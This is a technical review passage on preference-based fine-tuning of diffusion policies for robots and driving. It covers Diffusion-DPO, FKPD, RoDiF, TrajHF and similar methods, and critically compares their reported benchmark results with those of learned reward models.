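DPR uses the denoising error to reward a separate policy. If the policy is a diffusion model, it can be trained directly on comparisons, because lowering its denoising error on an action makes it more likely to generate that action. The usual method is a diffusion version of direct preference optimisation (DPO). It can work well, but without a safeguard it can raise the error on both good and bad behaviour and ruin the policy.

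### Training without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed DPO for language models. They start from the usual goal of earning a high reward $r$ while staying close to a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. The best policy for any reward has a simple formula:

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

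$Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1 and is too costly to compute. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}+\beta\log Z(s)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(s)$ cancels when both actions start from the same state. That leaves a loss with no reward model in it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+|s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-|s)}\Big)\Big].$$

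Suppose fine-tuning doubles the probability of the preferred action and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta=1$, the difference inside the brackets is $\log 4\approx1.39$, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.8 that the preferred action wins. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly have the largest effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate.

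DPO is attractive because it avoids the reinforcement-learning stage. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* points out that every update in that stage needs fresh samples from the current model.

### Denoising error in place of a probability

The loss for fine-tuning on comparisons depends on the probability of each action. A language model can compute the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, but a diffusion model can reach the same action through countless denoising paths. Computing the action's exact probability requires summing over all of them.

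*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains the standard substitute, Diffusion-DPO, which came from image generation. It uses Jensen's inequality to bound the loss by one that treats each noise level separately, then approximates the log-probabilities with ordinary denoising errors. If $e_\theta$ is the error of the network in training, $e_{\text{ref}}$ that of a frozen copy, and $c$ a scale, the loss is $-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}(m)$ with the margin

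$$m=c\,\big[(e_{\text{ref}}(a^+)-e_\theta(a^+))-(e_{\text{ref}}(a^-)-e_\theta(a^-))\big].$$

An action's implicit score is therefore how much the new model reduces its denoising error relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model has an error of 1.0 on both actions in a comparison, and the new model has 0.8 on the preferred one and 1.1 on the rejected one. The improvements are 0.2 and −0.1, which differ by 0.3. With a scale of 5, the margin is 1.5 and the loss is about 0.20, down from 0.69 before training.

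As with C-DPR, the loss depends only on the difference between the two errors, so new errors of 1.4 and 1.7 would give the same loss. But here the network is also the policy. If both errors rise, it becomes less likely to generate either action and more likely to generate others that nobody compared, such as ones that make a robot fall.

### Keeping the policy close to the data

*Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (Shan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) presents FKPD, a method designed to prevent this. FKPD first trains a diffusion policy to clone all the recorded behaviour, good and bad, then fine-tunes the policy on comparisons between segments, with a forward KL penalty in place of the reverse KL penalty in DPO.

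The two penalties differ in whose actions they average over. Forward KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, is large when the new policy rarely takes actions that the reference policy takes often. Reverse KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is large when the new policy often takes actions that the reference policy rarely takes. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, or crash into it:

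| Policy | Left | Right | Crash | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly always left | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Often crashes | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Forward KL favours the policy that often crashes, because that policy still uses both sides. Judging by the definitions, reverse KL therefore looks like the better protection against actions outside the data.

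Shan and colleagues expect the opposite because of how each penalty enters the diffusion loss. In Diffusion-DPO, the reverse KL penalty appears only as the reference policy's errors, which are fixed numbers that shift the margin, so they can't stop both of the new policy's errors from rising. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's actions, and the recorded data can substitute for those. Minimising it then amounts to minimising the ordinary denoising loss on the recordings, so the penalty rises whenever the policy gets worse at reproducing them.

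FKPD's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(-\rho\,[\,e_\theta(\sigma^+)-e_\theta(\sigma^-)+\mu\,\bar e_\theta\,]\big)\big],$$

where $\bar e_\theta$ is the average error over the whole dataset, $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty and $\rho$ is a scale. There is no reference model, because Shan and colleagues derive the preference term from an objective that rewards randomness instead of closeness to a reference.

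They tested the penalty by replacing it with reverse KL or removing it. The table shows how much the success rate or return changed between the start and end of the preference stage.

| Task | Forward KL | Reverse KL | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | +40% | +22% | −42% |
| Drawer Open | +47% | +7% | −74% |
| Button Press | +59% | +61% | −100% |
| Walker2D, medium-replay | +75% | −89% | −95% |
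| Hopper, medium-replay | +65% | −34% | −98% |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | +15% | −45% | −101% |

This is strong evidence that fine-tuning on comparisons needs something to keep the policy close to the data, especially for locomotion. On the two tasks where Shan and colleagues tracked the errors, policies trained with reverse KL or no penalty learned to rank most pairs correctly, but their errors rose on both preferred and rejected segments. A later method, *DPDP* (2026), also adds a cloning loss to Diffusion-DPO. It uses no human judgements, taking its preferred actions from a Diffusion-QL policy and its rejected ones from a model of ordinary recorded behaviour.

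### FKPD's results

Shan and colleagues used six Meta-World tasks, each with 2,500 episodes from a policy that succeeded about half the time. One label set covers every pair among 2,500 segments, for a total of about 3.1 million comparisons. The other has 10,000 comparisons drawn from 20,000 segments, each used once. Both are far larger than the label sets used to test FTB and preference inversion.

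The scripted teacher compared segments by regret, meaning how far their actions fell short of the best available, instead of by total reward. Regret suits a DPO-style loss because it accounts for segments starting in different states, where $Z(s)$ would not cancel. It may be a worse fit for the usual reward model, which compares summed rewards.

The baselines were imitation of the preferred segments, IQL trained with a learned reward model (P-IQL), and Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which applies a DPO-style loss to an ordinary Gaussian policy. The averages below are success rates for the Meta-World tasks and normalised scores for the other tasks.

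| Data | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL | FKPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Meta-World tasks, 10,000 comparisons | 51.4 | 63.1 | 67.9 | 71.3 |
| Six locomotion datasets | 54.3 | 76.7 | 78.0 | 83.1 |
| Two Franka Kitchen datasets | not reported | 44.1 | 51.0 | 59.8 |
| Two Adroit datasets | not reported | 48.0 | 75.7 | 54.8 |

CPL is the most useful comparison because it differs from FKPD mainly in the type of policy. FKPD beat CPL on four of the six Meta-World tasks with either label set, most clearly on drawer opening (91% against 79% with 10,000 comparisons). FKPD did much worse than CPL on Adroit's pen-turning task.

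The locomotion result is weaker evidence for direct fine-tuning because Shan and colleagues also trained a critic on the preference labels there and used it to discard poor candidate actions. Part of FKPD's five-point lead over CPL may come from the critic. They write that FKPD beat CPL on five of the six datasets, but their reported scores show it ahead on four. The two Hopper rows also look swapped, since CPL scores 111 on the medium-replay data and only 65 on the better medium-expert data. Swapping them would not change the averages.

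### Do the rejected examples help?

The strength of FKPD's penalty also determines how much the policy learns from rejected segments. The pairs come from the same dataset as the penalty, so $\bar e_\theta$ is about halfway between the average errors on preferred and rejected segments. Shan and colleagues want the logistic function to operate where it is nearly a straight line. There, the loss is roughly proportional to

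$$\Big(1+\frac{\mu}{2}\Big)e_\theta(\sigma^+)-\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{2}\Big)e_\theta(\sigma^-).$$

FKPD uses $\mu=1$ for most Meta-World tasks, which gives rejected segments a third of the weight of preferred ones. For the D4RL tasks it uses $\mu=2$, so the second term vanishes and the method comes close to simply imitating the preferred segments. A diffusion policy fine-tuned only on preferred segments would therefore be an essential control, especially for locomotion. The paper does not specify whether its imitation baseline used a diffusion policy.

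In *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026) ran a similar control on real robots that folded trousers, sleeves and T-shirts. For each of nine folding styles, they collected 60 demonstrations of the wanted style and 60 of another style, which served as rejected examples. The score is the share of pick-and-place actions the robot completed correctly.

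In five of the nine cases, Diffusion-DPO beat a diffusion policy trained only on the desired style, but the two averaged about the same (0.55 and 0.56). Moletta and colleagues' method, RKO, averaged 0.69. It labels individual demonstrations as good or bad instead of pairing them, and gives more weight to those that resemble examples of the opposite kind. A variant that kept the labels but not the weighting did worse.

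Each policy had only ten attempts per style, with standard deviations of around 0.3, so differences in single cases mean little. Some of RKO's lead may also come from its starting policy, which was trained on 100 demonstrations with the same garment, while the imitation policy started from a different folding task.

### Following the policy's own denoising steps

Diffusion-DPO and FKPD add fresh noise to recorded actions and measure how well the policy removes it. This is an approximation, because the policy may have generated those actions along different denoising paths. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes D3PO, an alternative for images that uses the model's own denoising steps. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) extends this idea to robots, where every denoised action also changes the environment.

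One approach treats denoising and movement as one decision process. The state combines the environment's state $s$ with the random noise $a^K$ that the policy denoises into an action. The decision is the full chain of denoising results $a^{K-1},\dots,a^0$, but only the last, $a^0$, moves the robot. Then the environment changes, the policy draws new noise, and the process repeats.

Each denoising step draws from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance the policy computes. The probability of a whole chain is therefore the product of $K$ known probabilities, and DPO can use the ratio between the new policy and the reference policy:

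$$\beta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_\theta(a^{k-1}|a^k,s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^{k-1}|a^k,s)} .$$

A denoising step raises this score if its result is closer to the new policy's predicted mean than to the reference policy's. If the result is 0.1 from the new mean and 0.3 from the reference mean, and the standard deviation is 0.2, the log-ratio is $(0.09-0.01)/0.08=1$.

The calculation is exact for a single denoising chain but not for the final action, because other chains could produce the same action. It also requires the saved denoising steps, which ordinary recordings and human demonstrations don't include. RoDiF therefore can't use offline PbRL datasets without reconstructing those steps.

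### Matching steps one to one

People usually compare whole trajectories, but Vatsa and colleagues' loss compares single decisions. To train on whole-trajectory comparisons, they assume that each step of the preferred trajectory is likely to be better than the step at the same position in the rejected one.

This is stricter than FKPD, which adds up the errors over a segment and compares the totals. Suppose the preferred trajectory has margins of 2, 2 and −1 over three steps. The total is 3, so a loss on the sum is only 0.05 and the pair has little effect on training. If each step is compared separately, the third step has a loss of 1.31 and dominates training, even if the preferred trajectory really was worse at that step.

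Timing can also break the assumption. If the preferred robot pauses for a second before doing everything right, each of its steps is compared with a later stage of the other robot's attempt. If both robots begin identically and differ only in the last few seconds, all the earlier comparisons are noise. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses a similar problem in agents that operate phone apps. Their trajectories differ in length, so some steps are compared only with padding. The method gives more weight to steps that reflect the user's preference and less to padding. RoDiF does not weight steps this way.

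### Fine-tuning with wrong labels

RoDiF also aims to tolerate wrong labels. Vatsa and colleagues picture each label as a cut that removes the possible policies inconsistent with it. The policy people want remains if every label is correct, but a single wrong label removes it.

They therefore keep any policy that agrees with enough labels. The user estimates an upper limit $\gamma$ on the share of wrong ones, and with $\gamma=0.3$ a policy has to satisfy only 70%. For $M$ pairs of trajectories with $T$ steps, and leaving out a scaling factor close to 1, the loss is

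$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\operatorname{sigmoid}(m_{i,t})-(1-\gamma)MT\Big),$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is the margin for one pair of matching steps. Each comparison casts a vote between 0 and 1, so no single one can dominate. With a margin of −5, a standard DPO loss pulls on the policy with a slope of 0.99, while the vote has a slope of 0.007. That is useful if the label is wrong. If the label is right and the original policy strongly disagrees with it, the policy barely learns from it. Because the votes concern single steps, $\gamma$ also has to cover steps that break the one-to-one assumption.

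The tests used five simulated robot-arm tasks from D3IL, a benchmark whose demonstrations solve each task in several ways. Vatsa and colleagues chose one way as preferred, such as passing obstacles on the left. They collected 20 to 65 trajectories of each kind per task and paired every preferred trajectory with every rejected one, giving 400 to 2,500 pairs. Then they reversed the labels on a randomly chosen share of the pairs. The first four columns of figures show how often the policy behaved in the preferred way, and the last two show how often it completed the task.

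| Task | Before | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | Success before | Success, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| Pushing | 20% | 68% | 75% | 66% | 58% | 54% |
| Sorting | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% | 82% | 84% |
| Aligning | 82% | 90% | 89% | 86% | 5% | 8% |
| Stacking | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% | 23% | 27% |

Wrong labels did little damage to RoDiF. Averaged over the tasks, the rate of preferred behaviour fell from 67% with clean labels to 62% with 30% of labels wrong, and the success rate hardly changed. With clean labels, a standard DPO loss on the same step comparisons did about as well as RoDiF, but it fell behind as errors increased, so RoDiF's advantage seems to come from the voting. The result on Aligning is not very informative because the robot almost never finished the task.

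These errors were easy to tolerate, however, because each preferred trajectory in Avoid appears in 20 pairs. With 30% of labels reversed at random, a preferred trajectory would lose most of its pairs less than 2% of the time, so the labels are still enough to identify which trajectories people wanted. Wrong labels would do more harm if each trajectory appeared in only one pair, or if the errors followed a pattern, like the confusion between similar segments that Li, Kethireddy and Das simulated.

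Users also have to choose $\gamma$ without knowing the true error rate. On Avoid with 20% wrong labels, $\gamma$ worked when it matched or slightly exceeded the true rate, but 0.8 was too high. Before fine-tuning, the policy gets half a vote from every comparison, which already meets the low requirement set by 0.8. This may explain the failure. Vatsa and colleagues set $\gamma$ for Avoid and Pushing according to the error rate they had introduced. They used 0.45 for all three other tasks, which is more realistic.

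### Driving styles

Carmakers could use such methods because several routes through traffic can be safe and people differ over which one they like. But the two best-known attempts to fine-tune diffusion planners for driving style, TrajHF and M-Diffusion Planner, use reinforcement learning without pairwise labels. *FDPP* (2025) learns a reward from comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune a diffusion policy on that reward, with a KL penalty on each denoising step.

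Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) presented TrajHF in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a diffusion model on up to six million samples of ordinary driving to plan a car's next four seconds. To find moments when driving style matters, they looked at when human drivers took over from the automated system, for example because it was too cautious. The resulting preference dataset has 4,489 clips with 78,041 frames of "aggressive" driving, such as overtaking a cyclist instead of following.

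A plan's reward is its closeness to the path the aggressive driver took. The model generates eight plans for each scene, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. This method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), needs no separate network to estimate values, as Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*. A small cloning loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

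Li and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same clips. Reinforcement learning brought the average plan 25% closer to the aggressive driver's path, against 16% for supervised fine-tuning. On ordinary driving, reinforcement learning also brought the average plan 13% closer to the human path, while supervised fine-tuning moved it 18% further away. But reinforcement learning reduced the variety of plans by 29% on the aggressive clips.

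Five professional annotators then judged 199 scenes in which the original model's style had been clearly wrong. They rated the reinforcement-learning model at least as aggressive as the original 75% of the time, and the supervised model 65% of the time. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model identical to the original would score 100%, and these figures can't show how often the annotators saw an improvement. TrajHF's widely quoted score of 94 on the NavSim driving benchmark comes from a model that had not trained on the preference data.

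In *Drive As You Like*, Fan, Luo and colleagues (2025) define each of M-Diffusion Planner's driving styles as a weighted sum of speed, acceleration, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) and distance to the car in front, rather than learning it from human judgements. The planner has a separate output layer for each style, and GRPO trains one layer at a time while the rest of the network stays frozen. A language model selects a style based on a request such as "I am running late for work", and it chose correctly for about 97% of 1,000 test requests.

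Fan and colleagues measured speed, jerk and collisions in 2,000 recorded scenes. The last two columns are scores out of 100 on two test sets from the nuPlan driving simulator.

| Style | Speed (m/s) | Jerk (m/s³) | Collisions | Val14 | Test14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.6 | 2.66 | 0.85% | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Aggressive | 12.5 | 2.43 | 1.20% | 82.6 | 74.3 |
| Conservative | 9.6 | 2.58 | 0.90% | 85.5 | 76.0 |
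| Comfortable | 11.0 | 1.85 | 1.10% | 88.7 | 81.3 |

The styles differ in the intended directions, but driving quality suffers. Fan and colleagues call the loss slight, yet it reaches 13 points on Test14. Longer training makes it worse. When they rewarded conservative driving directly for 20 epochs, average speed fell by 19% and the simulator score dropped from 93 to 62. As with FKPD, training too hard on one preference makes the planner worse at other parts of its task.

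The evidence from driving on fine-tuning with real comparisons comes from models that do not use diffusion. *VL-DPO* (2026) applies DPO to MotionLM, a motion predictor. A vision-language model supplies up to 11 comparisons per scene, while the human data supplies three. On a score based on human ratings, DPO with the vision-language model's comparisons reached 7.44 alone and 8.16 when combined with imitation of the path people rated best. The same combination with human comparisons reached 8.01. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the construction of the pairs the central design choice in such methods.

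## With the same labels, do diffusion methods beat learned reward models?

In their own papers, FTB, CAMP and C-DPR all score higher on average than reward models trained on the same labels. The table below shows these comparisons, taken from Zhang and colleagues (FTB), Yu and colleagues (CAMP) and Pang and colleagues (C-DPR). Meta-World results are success rates and the others are normalised scores. The crowd labels come from Uni-RLHF, a public collection of human preference labels for D4RL recordings. DTR is a recent policy-learning method that normally uses MLP reward models.

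| Test | Label source | Labels per task | Datasets | Seeds | Diffusion method | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTB, locomotion | Scripted | 15 | 6 | 5 | 85.5 | OPRL 79.5, Preference Transformer 70.9 |
| FTB, Meta-World | Scripted | 30 | 5 | 5 | 70% | OPRL 37%, Preference Transformer 33% |
| FTB, locomotion | Human | Not stated | 9 | 5 | 77.4 | OPRL 71.7, Preference Transformer 68.8 |
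| CAMP, locomotion | Scripted | Not stated | 9 | "Multiple" | 71.6 | Preference Transformer 65.7, OPRL 61.4 |
| C-DPR with IQL, locomotion | Crowd | 2,000 | 9 | 5 | 79.3 | MLP 72.7, Transformer 75.7 |
| C-DPR with IQL, Adroit | Crowd | Not stated | 6 | 5 | 29.0 | MLP 20.1, Transformer 21.3 |
| C-DPR in DTR, locomotion | Crowd | 2,000 | 9 | 5 | 82.5 | MLP 81.5 |

Most leads are between 4 and 10 points. A baseline that fails on just one dataset can produce a lead of that size, because an 80-point drop there lowers a nine-dataset average by about 9 points. The results on each dataset therefore matter more than the averages.

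### FTB's locomotion lead comes from Hopper

With human labels, FTB's advantage almost disappears when the three Hopper datasets are left out:

| Method | All nine datasets | Three Hopper datasets | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTB | 77.4 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| OPRL | 71.7 | 71.3 | 71.9 |
| Preference Transformer | 68.8 | 63.9 | 71.3 |
| Plain reward model with IQL | 63.7 | 44.7 | 73.3 |

The plain reward model has the lowest overall average of the four methods but the highest on HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Results with scripted labels are similar. Without the two Hopper datasets, Preference Transformer averages 79.0, FTB 78.0, the plain reward model 76.8 and OPRL 73.7.

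FTB's worst result is on HalfCheetah's medium dataset, where it scored 35.1 and the reward models scored 46.7 to 48.4. Even imitating the best tenth of the recordings scored 42.5. The dataset's recordings all come from one half-trained policy, so the result fits the earlier finding that FTB needs recordings of varied quality.

Hopper's robot has one leg, so a few bad actions end the episode. FTB should do well on this task because it doesn't train a policy to maximise unreliable per-step rewards. On Hopper's medium-expert dataset with human labels, FTB scored 110.0, while OPRL scored 81.4.

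The plain reward model's Hopper scores are suspiciously low. It scored 11.6 on the medium-replay dataset, the same figure Kim and colleagues had published for their ordinary reward network. With Uni-RLHF's crowd labels, an MLP reward model and IQL scored 87.1 on that dataset in the benchmark's own runs and 91.7 when Pang and colleagues repeated the test. Replacing 11.6 with 87.1 would raise the plain model's nine-dataset average from 63.7 to 72.1 and cut FTB's lead from 14 points to 5. Because the labels differ, this substitution only shows how much the comparison depends on one score. Zhang and colleagues report the variation between runs only for FTB, so readers can't tell how typical the low score was.

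### FTB on robot-arm tasks

Meta-World provides better evidence for FTB, because its lead there does not depend on one task. These are the success rates with 30 scripted labels, as percentages:

| Task | Plain reward model | OPRL | Preference Transformer | FTB | IQL, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Button Press | 23 | 57 | 16 | 100 | 70 |
| Drawer Open | 26 | 63 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
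| Plate Slide | 0 | 44 | 45 | 51 | 62 |
| Sweep-Into | 0 | 21 | 18 | 97 | 57 |
| Average | 10 | 37 | 33 | 70 | 61 |

FTB clearly beats every reward model on three of the five tasks. On Plate Slide, its lead is within its own variation between runs, and no preference method can do Assembly.

FTB also beats IQL with the true reward on Button Press and Sweep-Into. The true reward already specifies which behaviour is good, so FTB's advantage must come partly from how its policy learns. IQL has to estimate the long-term value of each action, whereas FTB's policy copies complete successful attempts.

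Copying alone isn't enough on Sweep-Into, though. Imitating the tenth of the data with the highest true return succeeded only 7% of the time, compared with 97% for FTB. That tenth is about 40 of the 400 trajectories in each Meta-World dataset, while FTB clones 100 generated trajectories. The improvement could come from the generated trajectories, the larger number of examples, or both. Cloning the 100 highest-scoring recordings would separate these explanations, but FTB's evaluation doesn't include that control.

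### CAMP and its baselines

CAMP's lead over Preference Transformer comes from one dataset, Hopper medium-expert, where CAMP scored 108.9 and Preference Transformer scored 44.0. On the other eight datasets, Preference Transformer averaged 68.4 and CAMP averaged 66.9. Zhang and colleagues measured 77.8 for Preference Transformer on the same Hopper dataset, using 15 scripted labels. Replacing 44.0 with that score would cut CAMP's overall lead from 6 points to 2.

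OPPO is the most informative baseline for CAMP because it represents preferences in much the same way but uses a conventional policy, so comparing the two comes closest to isolating the diffusion planner's contribution. However, OPPO's score is also the least certain. Its published results average 79.7, which is 8 points above CAMP, but when Yu and colleagues ran its official code with default settings, it averaged 59.2, or 12 points below CAMP. The score fell from 88.9 to 29.7 on Hopper's medium-replay data and from 71.7 to 19.7 on Walker2D's. Whether CAMP does better than OPPO therefore depends on which OPPO results are used.

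CAMP also trails IQL with the true reward by 10 points (71.6 against 81.6). FTB trails the same baseline by about 4 points when it uses human labels, and C-DPR trails it by about 2 when it uses crowd labels.

### C-DPR with three policy algorithms

Pang and colleagues paired each reward model with three offline algorithms: IQL, TD3+BC, and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which deliberately underestimates the value of actions that are missing from the data. With crowd labels, the averages over nine locomotion datasets were:

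| Algorithm | MLP | Transformer | DPR | C-DPR | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 72.7 | 75.7 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 81.6 |
| TD3+BC | 45.9 | 53.8 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 76.5 |
| CQL | 52.4 | 57.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 | 78.3 |

The Transformer averages here are calculated from the nine individual results, because the printed averages for IQL (71.5) and TD3+BC (51.8) do not match them. With IQL, the recalculated average makes the Transformer the best ordinary reward model and reduces C-DPR's lead over the best such model from 6.6 points to 3.6.

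The much larger gaps with TD3+BC and CQL partly reflect baselines that failed outright. On Hopper's medium-replay data, CQL scored 2.3 with the MLP's rewards and 95.1 with the true ones. Someone with an MLP reward model would use IQL instead. With the best algorithm for each type of reward model, C-DPR leads by 81.1 to 75.7. C-DPR's ability to work with all three algorithms is still useful in offline learning, where testing several policies in the environment may be impossible.

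Unlike FTB's lead, C-DPR's lead does not come from Hopper. With IQL and crowd labels, C-DPR averaged 76.2 across the six HalfCheetah and Walker2D datasets, while the MLP and the Transformer each averaged 70.7. C-DPR beat the MLP on all six. More than half of its lead over the Transformer came from Walker2D's medium-replay dataset, where the Transformer's standard deviation was 17 points.

C-DPR can lead to a higher-scoring policy without modelling people's preferences more accurately. With TD3+BC on Hopper's medium dataset, the policy trained on C-DPR's rewards scored 91.0, compared with 60.4 for the one trained on the environment's true reward. Pang and colleagues conclude that the true reward may not suit offline learning. The scale and spread of the rewards also affect these algorithms, so a reward model can help just by producing rewards that are easier to learn from.

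With scripted labels, C-DPR's lead over the MLP narrows to less than half a point with TD3+BC and about one point with IQL. Plain DPR remains 5 to 6 points ahead of the MLP with either algorithm, so which version of the method is better depends on whether people or a script supplied the labels. About two thirds of DPR's lead with IQL comes from one dataset, Hopper medium-replay, where DPR scored 91.8 and the MLP 56.5.

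### Adroit

On the simulated hand, C-DPR helps only with IQL, where it averaged 29.0, slightly above the 28.6 for the true reward. C-DPR scored 4.6 with CQL and −0.2 with TD3+BC, while the MLP scored 4.8 and 0.5. Pang and colleagues attribute the low scores to unsuitable algorithms. Even the true reward averaged only 3.4 with CQL and 0.2 with TD3+BC, which supports that explanation.

Most of the gain with IQL comes from the pen-turning task. With human demonstrations as data, C-DPR scored 88.3 on this task, compared with 62.3 for the Transformer and 57.2 for the MLP. No reward model scored above 7 on the door and hammer tasks, so those four datasets are little help in comparing reward quality.

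Even the pen result depends on the baseline. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, which also uses Uni-RLHF labels, reports a score of 99.8 for IQL with a learned reward on the same pen dataset and an average of 38.1 over the same six datasets, both higher than C-DPR's. The Adroit results can't establish that a diffusion reward is better until someone explains why two runs of nominally the same baseline differ by more than 40 points on the pen task.

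### DTR, a stronger method with ordinary rewards

That paper's main contribution is DTR, which keeps MLP reward models but changes how the policy uses them. DTR is motivated by stitching, in which offline algorithms can join pieces of different recordings into a new route. Stitching is valuable when rewards are accurate, but it also gives the policy more chances to find a step whose predicted reward is too high.

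The paper illustrates the danger with a small made-up problem in which all the recorded routes have labels. From one starting state, the policy can follow either of two recorded routes, or begin one of them and finish along a third recording:

| Route | True return | Return under learned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded route A | 4 | 4 |
| Recorded route B | 2 | 3 |
| Start of B joined to the end of another route | 3 | 4.5 |

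The learned rewards rank every labelled pair correctly but overrate one step. This makes the stitched route look best, so a policy that maximises learned value will choose it. A policy that imitates the recorded route with the highest estimated return will instead choose A, which is actually the best route.

DTR combines the two kinds of policy. It trains a Decision Transformer, a sequence model that predicts the next action from the recent history and a requested return, with the loss

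$$\mathcal{L}_\pi=\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i Q(s_i,\hat a_i)\Big].$$

The first term is the error in reproducing recorded trajectories, and $Q$ is the learned long-term value of the policy's action $\hat a_i$. The weight $\lambda$ starts near zero and rises steadily, so the policy first learns to follow good recordings and only later to improve on them by stitching. At run time, the model generates actions for five requested returns and takes the one with the highest $Q$. Like FTB, DTR relies on a trajectory's total score because it is more reliable than the individual rewards, but DTR doesn't use a diffusion model.

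DTR also trains several MLP reward models and normalises their outputs before averaging them. An MLP tends to give similar rewards to different states, and normalising makes the differences clearer.

With crowd labels, DTR averaged 82.9 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 73.3 for IQL with MLP rewards. Its average fell to 79.6 with a constant $\lambda$ and to 80.3 without the normalisation. On Adroit, DTR averaged 49.1. The paper also compares DTR with FTB, but it took FTB's score of 77.4 from Zhang and colleagues, whose human labels came from a different source. That comparison is therefore only suggestive, and settling it would require rerunning FTB on the crowd labels.

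Pang and colleagues replaced DTR's rewards with C-DPR's. The average rose only from 81.5 to 82.5, which is still slightly below the 82.9 published for DTR with MLP rewards. Larger changes in both directions lie behind that small gain:

| Datasets | DTR with MLP rewards, rerun | DTR with C-DPR | DTR with MLP rewards, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Hopper | 98.5 | 93.0 | 97.6 |
| Other six | 73.0 | 77.3 | 75.5 |
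| All nine | 81.5 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

C-DPR again raised scores on HalfCheetah and Walker2D but lowered them on Hopper, mainly on the medium-replay data, where the score fell from 93.0 to 81.0. Part of the improvement elsewhere may come from an unlucky rerun of the baseline. On Walker2D's medium dataset, C-DPR scored 87.4 and the rerun baseline scored 79.0, but the baseline's published score was 86.6.

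The policy-learning method mattered far more than the reward model. Switching from IQL to DTR while keeping the MLP's rewards added about 9 points, whereas replacing those rewards with C-DPR's within DTR added one point. Much of C-DPR's benefit to IQL may therefore come from protecting against weaknesses in IQL that DTR removes in another way.

### FTB against C-DPR

Pang and colleagues also compare their rewards with FTB on six medium-replay and medium-expert datasets. FTB averages 86.7, C-DPR with IQL averages 86.5, and plain DPR with IQL averages 83.6. FTB scores higher than C-DPR on both Hopper datasets and HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, while C-DPR scores higher on both Walker2D datasets and HalfCheetah's medium-replay data.

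The FTB scores are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published for human labels. The paper does not identify the labels used for the DPR and C-DPR scores in this comparison, and these scores differ from its crowd-label results on the same datasets. The comparison is rough at best, but it gives no sign that generating whole trajectories produces better policies than scoring single steps.

### The same baseline, many scores

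It would be tempting to rank all these methods in one list by their D4RL averages. The scores for a single baseline on a single dataset show why that would be a mistake. These are results for Preference Transformer, or a Transformer reward model of the same type, on Hopper's medium-replay data:

| Where the score appears | Labels | Policy algorithm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTB comparison | Scripted, 15 | IQL | 31.4 |
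| FTB comparison | Human | IQL | 84.5 |
| CAMP comparison | Scripted | IQL | 82.0 |
| DPR comparison, rerun | Crowd | IQL | 88.8 |
| DPR comparison, quoted from Uni-RLHF | Crowd | IQL | 22.7 |
| DPR comparison, rerun | Crowd | TD3+BC | 87.1 |
| DPR comparison, quoted from Uni-RLHF | Crowd | TD3+BC | 41.4 |
| DPR comparison, rerun | Crowd | CQL | 1.8 |
| DPR comparison, quoted from Uni-RLHF | Crowd | CQL | 53.0 |

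The scores range from 1.8 to 88.8. Some of that range has an obvious cause, such as the number of labels or the policy algorithm. But the rerun and quoted scores for IQL differ by 66 points, many times any diffusion method's average lead, even though they use the same collection of labels and the same algorithm. The standard deviations within each set of runs were only 2.3 and 0.8, so scores from five seeds can be close together and still be misleading if the code or settings differ.

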